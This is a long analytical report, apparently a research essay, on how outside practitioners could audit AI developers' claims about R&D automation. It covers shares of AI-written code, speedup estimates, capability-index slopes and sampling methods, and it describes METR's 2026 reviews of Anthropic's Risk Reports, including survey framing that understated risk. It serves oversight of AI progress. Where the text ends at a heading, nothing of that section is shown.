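METR advises AI companies to survey managers or productivity researchers and ask about value instead of speed. Chan and colleagues suggest hiring outside organisations to run the surveys with a standard protocol. Both changes would improve the answers, but the answers would still be opinions.

### Capability trends

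A benchmark score is easy to check if the developer keeps the model and the test. The slope of a capability index depends on many more choices, such as which benchmarks and models it includes and where the baseline trend starts and ends. Todd describes how Anthropic's version of Epoch's index made Claude Mythos Preview look like six months of progress in two months, while an outside estimate put the model on trend after converting Anthropic's data to Epoch's scale. A developer that chose its baseline after seeing the results would fail the test of neutrality, even if every score were correct.

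Chan and colleagues propose a related measure: how much less computing power is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. It tracks progress more directly than any count of code, but it doesn't separate gains from better algorithms, better data and larger training runs. A practitioner could attest to the trend under a rule fixed in advance, without attesting to its cause.

### Time, money and chips

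*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, several of which use records that companies already keep. The simplest for an accountant to attest is the capital share of research spending, which is computing costs for R&D divided by total R&D costs. This share should rise as AI takes over work from people. Companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes, and the definitions of R&D in tax law could make the figures comparable across companies.

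But the capital share can rise for reasons other than automation. Suppose a developer spends $900 million on computing for research and $300 million on staff, a capital share of 75%. If it doubles the size of its training runs and its computing bill reaches $1.8 billion, the share rises to 86%, though AI may be doing no more of the work than before. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the metric together with how computing power is divided among activities. A shift towards running models for the company's own staff would be better evidence of automation than a larger training budget. Developers regard that breakdown as highly sensitive, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for initial training.

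Another proposal is to track researchers' time with software that classifies what is on their screens. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and employees might object to the monitoring. Its categories would also need fixed definitions, because otherwise two companies could record the same work differently, one as "debugging" and the other as "reviewing AI output".

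Headcount is easier to measure but ambiguous. A drop might mean that AI has replaced some researchers, or that the company ran short of money. Chan and colleagues also expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a developer might hire more people while AI does a growing share of the work.

The last column of this table is an inference from the IAASB's conditions, and no standard-setter has ruled on these metrics.

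| Metric | What the practitioner would measure | Records | Main way it misleads | Strongest engagement it could bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code share | Merged lines credited to AI | Merge records, agent logs | Readers mistake use of AI for speed | Reasonable assurance |
| Code per engineer | Lines per contributor in two periods | Merge and staff records | Wordier code looks like more work | Reasonable assurance on the count |
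| Staff survey | Answers to a fixed question | Invitations, raw responses | People misjudge their own speed | Reasonable assurance on the tally, none on the speedup |
| Controlled trial | Time spent on randomly assigned tasks | Protocol, assignment log, timesheets | The keenest AI users and best-suited tasks drop out | Reasonable assurance that the developer followed the protocol |
| Capability-index slope | Change in scores under a fixed rule | Test outputs, model dates | The choice of baseline drives the result | Reasonable assurance on the past trend, none on its cause |
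| Researcher time allocation | Hours by type of activity | Time-tracking logs | Hours don't measure output | Agreed-upon procedures until the software has a known error rate |
| Capital share of R&D | Computing costs as a share of the total | Ledgers, payroll, chip-usage logs | Larger training runs also raise it | Reasonable assurance |

### What eight times as much code implies

The metrics that a third party could attest to mostly measure activity. Readers want to know the labour speedup, and researchers disagree about how to infer it from activity. Estimates of the speedup at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 range from about 1.6x to the 4x that its staff reported, with Kwa's estimate at 2.5x.

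Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) separates three kinds of "uplift", or gain from AI. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do their pre-AI work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do their present work than they could without AI. Uplift in value compares the worth of what they produce with and without AI. If people divide their time sensibly, uplift in value lies between the other two.

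METR's examples involve an engineer whose coding becomes two or five times as fast, but the same method works for a factor of eight. Suppose a researcher now codes eight times as fast as before and still spends half of each day coding.

- The old day's work now takes 0.5/8 + 0.5 = 0.56 of a day, so the uplift on old tasks is about 1.8.
- The new day's work would take 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 = 4.5 days without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 4.5.
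- If the value of the work is the square root of code output times other output, it rises by √8, or about 2.8.

An employee who reports a productivity multiplier of four and a critic who puts it below two could be describing the same day. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of their new tasks. Anthropic limits the question to projects staff would have worked on anyway, which should reduce this error but probably doesn't remove it, because a researcher can do many small jobs within an old project that nobody would have bothered with before. METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task".

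Kwa's estimate is for value. In the simplest version of the model, the labour speedup equals *M* raised to the power *β*, where *M* is the increase in code output and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the speedup is 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

Kwa estimates that eight times the code would speed up research by nearly the same factor whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would sensibly move time from coding to other work, so an eightfold output would mean that AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The speedup is then 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding and need only a 4.8-fold gain per hour, which gives a speedup of 2.91. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up important code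 much less than low-stakes code, the range falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The result is much more sensitive to *β*, which Kwa fixes at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable. Since 8^(1/3) = 2, the basic model gives a speedup below 2 if Anthropic's researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI.

The speedup estimate also depends on the quality of the new code. Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI makes code 1.83 times as wordy, which cuts the eightfold increase to about 4.4 and the speedup to between 1.84 and 2.08. But Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026, and Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of that rise because AI was already writing most of the code when it began. If AI also helped with other work, a 1.3-fold gain on everything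 except code would raise the speedup estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and reaching a much lower estimate doesn't require extreme assumptions. If the new code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and the basic formula gives 1.6.

That happens to match the estimate that Todd attributes to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Todd is also sceptical of the fourfold survey answer because the survey was informal and drew more answers from heavy users of AI. He notes that the earlier Opus 4.6 completed 14-hour software tasks half the time, but had an 80% success rate only on tasks of about an hour. Those tasks are tidier than most research, so Todd thinks the model could automate less than half of a researcher's work, which would mean a speedup below 2.

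METR's first trial is the sceptics' best evidence, but it doesn't support an estimate as low as 1.6. Developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, the true figure would be about 2.7 or 2.8. But they are different people using much better tools, so their error could be larger or smaller. The present evidence fits anything from about 1.6 to 2.8, and the higher end is plausible only if most of the new code is worth having.

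Session logs don't establish the real productivity gain either. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) estimates that seven METR technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats this range as a soft upper bound on the real gain because people choose to use AI where it helps most.

Converting a labour speedup into a progress speedup is another disputed step. Kwa cites a rule from Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute held constant, a labour speedup of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling progress takes a labour speedup of about 3.5. A true fourfold labour speedup would therefore make progress 2.1 times as fast, but Todd reports that Anthropic expects less than a doubling from the same gain.

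A practitioner could confirm the line count, and might confirm the share of time spent coding if the developer had tracked it. A developer could also measure wordiness by sampling code from before and after it adopted AI and removing every line that does nothing. But no record shows how much a line of code contributes to research. If a developer published a conversion formula, a practitioner could attest that the developer had applied it correctly, but this would be useful only if readers accepted the formula.

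### Who would write the criteria?

Greenhouse gas accounting has had the same difficulty, since companies often calculate their emissions from something else they can count. A firm might multiply the fuel it burned by an emissions factor, the amount of gas released per litre. The AUASB accepts this method as well as direct measurement. It is more cautious about less settled methods, such as those for estimating air travel emissions, which can give widely varying answers from identical data. The AUASB says it may be appropriate to leave such figures out of the engagement. If they stay in, the company should choose its method objectively and describe it fully, along with the uncertainties. A speedup calculated from lines of code is much more like the air travel estimate than the fuel calculation.

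The emissions rules came from outside the accounting profession. In the late 1990s the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development brought together a steering group to write them. Companies, campaign groups and governments took part, and the GHG Protocol launched in 2001 with a standard for corporate reporting. According to a participant quoted by the WRI, companies joined for their reputations, and once one had joined, its peers didn't want to be left behind.

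The GHG Protocol explains that its corporate standard aims to produce a verifiable emissions inventory but contains no rules for verification. Those rules came much later, in ISAE 3410, *Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements*, which the IAASB approved in March 2012 for periods ending on or after September 30, 2013. In the explanatory memorandum to the draft, the board noted that many accountants were already giving assurance on sustainability reports and had been asking for dedicated standards for years. The IAASB has since included the subject in a general sustainability standard, and the IAASB (2025) announced that ISAE 3410 expires on December 15, 2026.

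The history of greenhouse gas reporting suggests that AI developers don't need a special assurance standard before anyone can attest to their figures. Accountants attested to emissions figures for years using general standards and a shared way of measuring. By 2010, more than 85% of 2,487 companies in one survey used the GHG Protocol, directly or through another programme. Research productivity has no shared measurement rule, so a practitioner has to work with whatever rules the developer wrote for itself.

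The IAASB allows such criteria, but presumes criteria suitable only if they are relevant to the readers and come from law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process. It also considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped choose the criteria. The AUASB calls for special care over neutrality when a company's own rules differ from those its industry generally uses. Developers could write common rules quickly because they know their systems, but they would be tempted to choose measures that make them all look good. Rules from METR or *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would be more neutral, but based on less knowledge of what the logs contain. A joint body like the one behind the GHG Protocol could combine the developers' knowledge with the outsiders' neutrality.

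Rules for productivity metrics would also go out of date faster than rules for carbon accounting, because a line of code or a benchmark can lose its meaning from one model to the next, while a tonne of carbon dioxide stays the same. Chan and colleagues expect any set of metrics to need updating. A small first version could set rules for what developers already count, such as how to credit a line of code to AI, who belongs in the denominator, and which costs are research. Conversion formulas could wait until there is better evidence about them.

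Practitioners can also start before a full set of rules exists. When a company is new to emissions reporting and its records are unreliable, the AUASB suggests starting with agreed-upon procedures and moving to assurance in a later period. AI developers with only a year or two of agent logs could do the same.

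## How would an auditor test a claim about AI-written code?

Suppose the hypothetical developer with the 80% claim hires a practitioner to give reasonable assurance on it. The example below uses invented numbers, but the sampling rules and the weaknesses of authorship records are real.

### Deciding what counts

The practitioner starts with the developer's definition of the metric, because one company can truthfully publish several percentages. Anthropic, for example, publishes one for merged code and another for all code, including scripts. Suppose the invented developer again merged 10 million lines, 8 million of them written by AI, and its staff also produced 15 million lines of scripts and experiments, with AI writing 14.5 million of them. AI then wrote 80% of the merged code and 90% of all the code (22.5 ÷ 25).

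The wider figure is harder to test because it includes throwaway scripts, which nobody has to keep, whereas merges leave a lasting record. Readers can also easily confuse the two figures. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the share of production code as more than 80%, although its headline uses the higher number.

The counting rule needs much more detail than "merged code". Anthropic publishes such a rule for the analytics it offers to business customers of Claude Code. The software compares the lines that a merged pull request (a proposed change to the codebase) adds with Claude's sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after. It ignores differences in spacing and capitalization, and skips very short lines and files that other tools generate. It counts a pull request as made with Claude Code if even one line came from Claude. A team that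 wrote 99 of every 100 lines by hand could report that AI had contributed to all its pull requests.

Anthropic's internal count, by contrast, includes auto-generated lines. If tools had generated 800,000 of the invented developer's 10 million lines, excluding them would raise AI's share from 80% to 87%. The rule also has to cover code produced by a script that an agent wrote. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format for recording who wrote each line, would credit that code to the agent.

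Deleted code can move the figure the other way. If an agent adds 1,000 lines in April and replaces them all in May, a count of merged lines includes 2,000 lines, of which only 1,000 remain. Suppose that by June 30 the developer had deleted 2.5 million of AI's 8 million lines and 200,000 of the other 2 million. AI's share would be 80% of merged lines but 75% of surviving lines. Either measure is legitimate, but the developer has to choose one before seeing the results.

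Mixed authorship is the hardest part of the definition. Cursor's format has four categories: human, AI, mixed and unknown. Mixed includes AI code that a person edited and human code that AI edited. Suppose the developer's records show 74% AI, 12% mixed, 12% human and 2% unknown. The AI share is 86% if every mixed line counts as AI-written and 74% if none does. Anthropic's customer analytics exclude from Claude's total any code that developers have changed by more than 20%. Under that rule, the AI share would be 80% if half the mixed lines fall within the limit.

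The choice of rule can therefore change the figure by 12 points, more than any of the sampling errors below. If a developer published the mixed share next to its headline number, readers could see how much that number depends on the rule.

### Checking that the list is complete

The practitioner then needs a list of every change merged in the period. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each change has 250 lines, so there are 40,000 changes.

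Audit sampling standards were written for financial audits, but the practitioner can borrow their methods. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), which conforms to the international standard, requires evidence that the list being sampled is complete. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard, explains that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones. So the practitioner would extract the list directly from the version-control system, which stores the history of the code, and compare it with the developer's spreadsheet. They would also need a list of all the company's repositories from another source, such as the administrator's account or the hosting bills.

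If the spreadsheet omitted a repository with 500,000 lines, of which AI wrote a fifth, the true share would be 77% (8.1 ÷ 10.5). Testing every change on the spreadsheet would not reveal the omission.

Once the list is complete, the practitioner recomputes the percentage by applying the published rule to the raw merge data. This catches arithmetic errors and any files or dates that the developer's software mishandled. In the illustration, the recomputed share is 80%. But the result depends on the authorship labels, which could still be wrong.

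### Testing the authorship records

A practitioner can't reliably tell who wrote a change by reading it. For *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits (saved changes) from 1,226 public repositories, removed the labels identifying coding agents, and trained software to recognise the agents' work. On the full test set, their most precise detector was right about only 33% of the commits it flagged as an agent's.

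That score is low partly because agents made only about 6% of the commits. If the detector made errors at the same rates in a company where AI made 80% of commits, about 97% of the commits it flagged would be AI's, but it would still miss half of AI's commits. The detector relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In the typical repository, Claude Code's messages were 73 words long and people's were 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, their main detector scored 0.54 on Claude Code's work, where 0.5 is chance.

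Records made when the code is written are better evidence, but only if they are accurate. Coding tools often add a label naming the agent as co-author, but many let users turn it off, so AI-written code can go unlabeled. Labels can also overstate AI's contribution. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began naming its Copilot assistant as co-author of commits that Copilot had not helped with, even for users who had disabled the AI features.

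*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in open-source AI projects by mid-2026, and treats that figure as a minimum. A developer with good session logs should be able to trace AI use more completely than public projects that depend on optional labels.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's agents save a log of every session, and its attribution software must check each merged change against those logs before labelling it. The practitioner first tests whether this control works by sampling merged changes and recording whether the software checked each one. This is an attribute sample because each result is yes or no.

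If the control fails on a fraction *p* of changes, the chance of finding no failures in *n* randomly chosen changes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 5% and a sample of 59, the chance is 0.95^59, or about 0.048, and it is lower for higher failure rates. A practitioner who finds no failures in 59 changes can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. This is the smallest sample that gives that confidence. The required sample size barely depends on the total number of changes, so 59 is enough for 40,000 merges or 4 million.

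The PCAOB uses a sample of 60 in its example and warns that two or more failures may mean an unacceptably high risk. Even one failure weakens the result considerably. According to McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an AICPA guide, one failure in 60 means the true failure rate could be as high as 7.7%. With one failure in 100, that limit falls to 4.7%.

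However, the practitioner should choose the sample size in advance. If they test 60 changes and add another 40 only when they find one failure, a control that really fails 5% of the time has about a 6.5% chance of passing, because it can still pass after one failure.

Some developers might rely on engineers to confirm the label when approving a change. An approval is easy to sample, but it doesn't show that the engineer checked anything. Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026 human reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as reviewers left on pull requests in early 2024. The practitioner would have more reason to trust a label that software generated from a session log.

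### Sampling 400 changes

The practitioner tests the figure itself because a control can fail without producing a wrong label, and a working control can apply a bad rule. They draw 400 of the 40,000 changes at random and establish who wrote each one. They read the session log, compare the agent's output with the merged lines, check the model-usage bills for activity at the right time, and question the engineer if the evidence conflicts. The PCAOB allows the practitioner to use one sample to test both the control and the figure, but testing the control first could keep them from examining 400 changes with worthless logs.

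Suppose the developer's software had labelled 320 of the 400 changes as AI-written and 80 as human-written. The practitioner finds that people wrote 12 of the 320 and that AI wrote 4 of the 80. AI therefore wrote 312 of the 400 changes, or 78%, so the 80% claim is 2 points too high.

The margin of error depends on all 16 wrong labels, including those that cancel out. The auditor scores each change +1 if the label wrongly credits AI, −1 if it wrongly credits a person, and 0 if it is right.

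- The average score is (12 − 4) / 400 = 0.02, an overstatement of 2 points.
- The variance of the scores is 16/400 − 0.02² = 0.0396.
- The standard error is √(0.0396/400) = 0.00995, or about 1 point.
- The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 1.95 points.

The best estimate is therefore 78%, and the true share probably lies between 76% and 80%.

Code changes vary greatly in size. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit 21. If a practitioner weighted every change equally, an error in a 10-line fix would matter as much as one in a 50,000-line feature. For financial audits, the AUASB describes selecting individual dollars at random and examining the invoices that contain them. For code, the practitioner would select lines at random and examine the changes they belong to, which gives a larger change a proportionately larger chance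 of selection.

### What the errors do to the conclusion

Whether a 2-point overstatement matters depends on materiality. If the practitioner has decided that readers would care only about an error of 5 points or more, the 80% claim passes, because the overstatement is probably less than 4 points. If the limit is 2 points, the best estimate is at the limit and the true error is about as likely to be above it as below it, so the practitioner can't give a clean opinion on the 80% claim.

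The developer could change its claim to 78%. The margin of 1.95 points would then be barely inside the 2-point limit, but examining 1,600 changes instead of 400 would halve it to about 1 point. The AUASB warns that an estimate from a sample may not be precise enough to determine a correction. The practitioner might ask the developer to find out why the labels were wrong, fix the software and recalculate the share for all 40,000 changes.

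The sample must also be larger if the practitioner draws changes in clusters, such as 20 changes from each of 20 repositories. A practitioner might do this because getting access to every repository can take a long time. Engineers on one team use the same tools and tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra change from that team adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of changes per cluster and *ρ* measures how alike the errors within a cluster are. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large, so the 400 changes give only about as much precision as 138 independent ones.

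The margin then grows from 1.95 points to 3.3, and the practitioner can no longer rule out a 5-point error. Restoring the original precision would take 1,160 changes from 58 repositories. Drawing the 400 changes individually from the complete list avoids the problem.

Missing evidence can have a similar effect. The AUASB requires the auditor to count an item as an error if its records are missing and no suitable alternative test is available. If 8 more of the changes labelled as AI-written had no session log, the estimated overstatement would double to 4 points, even if AI had written all 8.

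| Evidence | Estimated overstatement (points) | 95% range (points) | Limit of 5 points | Limit of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 changes drawn individually | 2 | 0.05 to 3.95 | Claim passes | No clean opinion |
| 400 changes from 20 repositories | 2 | −1.3 to 5.3 | No clean opinion | No clean opinion |
| 1,160 changes from 58 repositories | 2 | 0.05 to 3.95 | Claim passes | No clean opinion |
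| 400 drawn individually, 8 more without logs | 4 | 1.6 to 6.4 | No clean opinion | No clean opinion |

### Staff who inflate the figure

The practitioner must also ask why the labels were wrong. Twelve errors scattered across the company suggest imperfect software. If nine of them came from one team in the last week of June, the practitioner would examine all that team's changes and ask whether anyone had set the team a target. The AUASB notes that errors with a common feature may be intentional and could indicate fraud.

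Employees do inflate measures of AI use when they think managers are watching. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by their consumption of tokens (the units of text that models process). Some employees ran the company's AI tool on pointless tasks to raise their totals. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, adds that Amazon had told staff the totals would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers looked at them anyway. A promise like Anthropic's not to reward line counts helps, but the practitioner would still need to ask staff what they believe their managers want.

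Relabelling human-written code can raise AI's share with far fewer lines than adding AI-written code. If AI wrote 7.5 million of 10 million lines, staff could lift its share from 75% to 80% by relabelling 500,000 human-written lines or by merging another 2.5 million AI-written ones. An engineer could also get human-written code counted as AI's without changing a label, by writing a function by hand and asking an agent to copy it into a new file. Software that matches lines to the agent's output might then count the function as AI-written. The practitioner can look for this by checking whether the code appeared in the engineer's prompt before it appeared in the agent's reply.

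Padding is harder to deal with because AI did write the extra lines and the labels are correct. A practitioner who noticed a burst of trivial merges could ask the developer to disclose it, and might doubt whether the measure was still suitable, but the 80% would be accurate under the published rule.

### Whether the code was useful

An accurate count also does not show whether the developer needed the code. Cursor says its format is not meant to judge the quality of AI's contributions, and a practitioner testing authorship would have no reason to judge it either.

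Other records offer only partial evidence of whether code was worth writing. The practitioner could measure how much of the code survived for three months, but some code survives because nobody runs it, and an experiment that staff delete after a day may have answered an important question. Bug reports identify faulty code but don't show whether the rest was useful. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, without letting them use AI to answer. This would test whether anyone understood the work, but a team can understand a feature that no one wants. If an agent wrote 500 lines for a product that the company cancelled a week later, all 500 would correctly count towards the 80%.

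## What have outside reviewers checked so far, and what did they find?

Three reviews that METR carried out at Anthropic in 2026 come closest so far to an outside check on a developer's research productivity. The first two covered sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the third was METR's own measurement of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR has said that it doesn't claim to be an auditor, but it saw records that other outsiders can't see, and in both Risk Reports it found statements that gave readers less information than Anthropic had.

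### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic treats AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it considered automation in those fields unlikely too.

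Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most automated tests, so those tests could no longer support the first step. The main evidence was an internal survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* mostly examines that survey. METR began work on March 6, when Anthropic sent it a private supplement with the survey questions, some results from internal monitoring for acceleration, and notes on its follow-up with respondents.

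The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% or 45% had to choose the same option. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, they would have unanimously chosen this answer, even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

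At first, eleven of the sixteen respondents chose the lowest option. Anthropic then messaged the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, anyone who had misread the question in the other direction kept their original answer. METR called this a minor issue because the summaries it saw gave no sign of strong pressure. That seems generous, given that nearly a third of the respondents had not given the reassuring answer at first and none of them counted against it after the follow-up.

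One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but its Risk Report stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". It would have been accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. In its May 8 summary, METR (2026) described Anthropic's statement as counting a missing response as a negative one, and rated this a significant issue. Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which slightly overstated what the survey had ruled out.

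METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it wrote an updated review without those two criticisms and published both versions together. One remaining criticism was that staff could read in the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and that in the key table Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample of 16 people was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of that size would have included none of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16).

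METR pointed out a larger gap in the argument, which a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but METR noted that AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without any model replacing a researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report, which it judged "inadequate to establish this".

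### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the question was how much AI sped up researchers, rather than whether it could replace them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in its new Risk Report that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. A doubling of speed is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI R&D.

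Anthropic was less certain in the private version than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's public wording was "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

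Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its best guess but left out the uncertainty, which was large compared with the distance to the threshold of 2. If the uncertainty around 1.97 had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 44%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate leaned high, and the best guess was really 1.8, the chance would still be about 16%. Readers of the public version would have had no reason to suspect either probability.

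In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". When the review came out nearly four months later, Anthropic was using newer models.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

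METR wrote that second review during a much larger project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published the same day. In the larger project, METR set out to measure the speedup itself and judge how much of it AI had caused.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review ran from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal records on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

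Much of the data was the kind developers rarely show anyone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the assessment that lists measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it, or without ever being released. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa, so it worked from scores that Anthropic provided.

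METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The most detailed public estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### Estimating the slope

AECI turns results on many benchmarks into one capability score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the document that accompanies a model release), puts Anthropic's version at about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method familiar from exam scoring. Each model gets a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the software looks for the values that best predict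 the observed results. A standard form of the equation is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models connect the tests.

The equation also shows why easy benchmarks are poor at separating strong models. With *a* = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and one more unit raises that only to 98%. A few badly written questions could hide a difference of that size or create a false one. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its models score close to the maximum. METR has a similar problem with its own tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*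 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

The analyst plots each model's score against time and fits one straight line before a break and another after it. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. On METR's chart, the later line rises by about 29 points a year, based on a LessWrong user's figure in dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*. A ratio of 1.9 then implies a rise of about 15 points a year before October 2025.

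Ten points near the top of the scale don't necessarily represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom, because the spacing depends on how the analyst assumes task difficulty is distributed. With the same model answers, the last year's 29 points might become 44 (a ratio of 2.9) if the analyst assumes the hardest tasks lie far apart, or 17 (a ratio of 1.1) if the analyst assumes they lie closer together. METR's estimates of this ratio under alternative assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports METR's view that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

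The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out an important source of error, the choice of which models to fit and how to space the scale, so some estimates below 1.5 are also reasonable.

METR's estimate also depends on which models are included, and it dropped to 1.4 with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the competitors' scores misleading and 1.9 the better figure for Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

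Mowshowitz notes that adding newer, unreleased internal models raised Anthropic's estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for a recent Haiku model. The internal models also make a lasting change in the trend's slope more likely. From released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then continued at the old pace. Anthropic's earlier analysis gave this some support, since it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the previous trend but the later Claude Opus 4.7 only about 1 point above it.

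A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. In an informal exercise with few data points, dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump adds points only once, while a steeper slope adds more every year.

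Epoch AI has compared several curves for capability data, including a single straight line, a line with a break, a quadratic and an exponential. If progress speeds up smoothly, no single number describes the acceleration. For example, a score that grows as the square of time gains 1 point in the first year, 3 in the second and 5 in the third. Progress in the third year is 1.67 times as fast as in the second, but 2.5 times as fast as the average of the first two.

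The figure therefore needs to be reported with its baseline, but retellings often didn't keep it. METR compared the recent rate with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compared the past year with the twelve months before it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The differences might be small here, but a practitioner's opinion on one of these claims would not cover the others.

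### The overall judgement and the 80%

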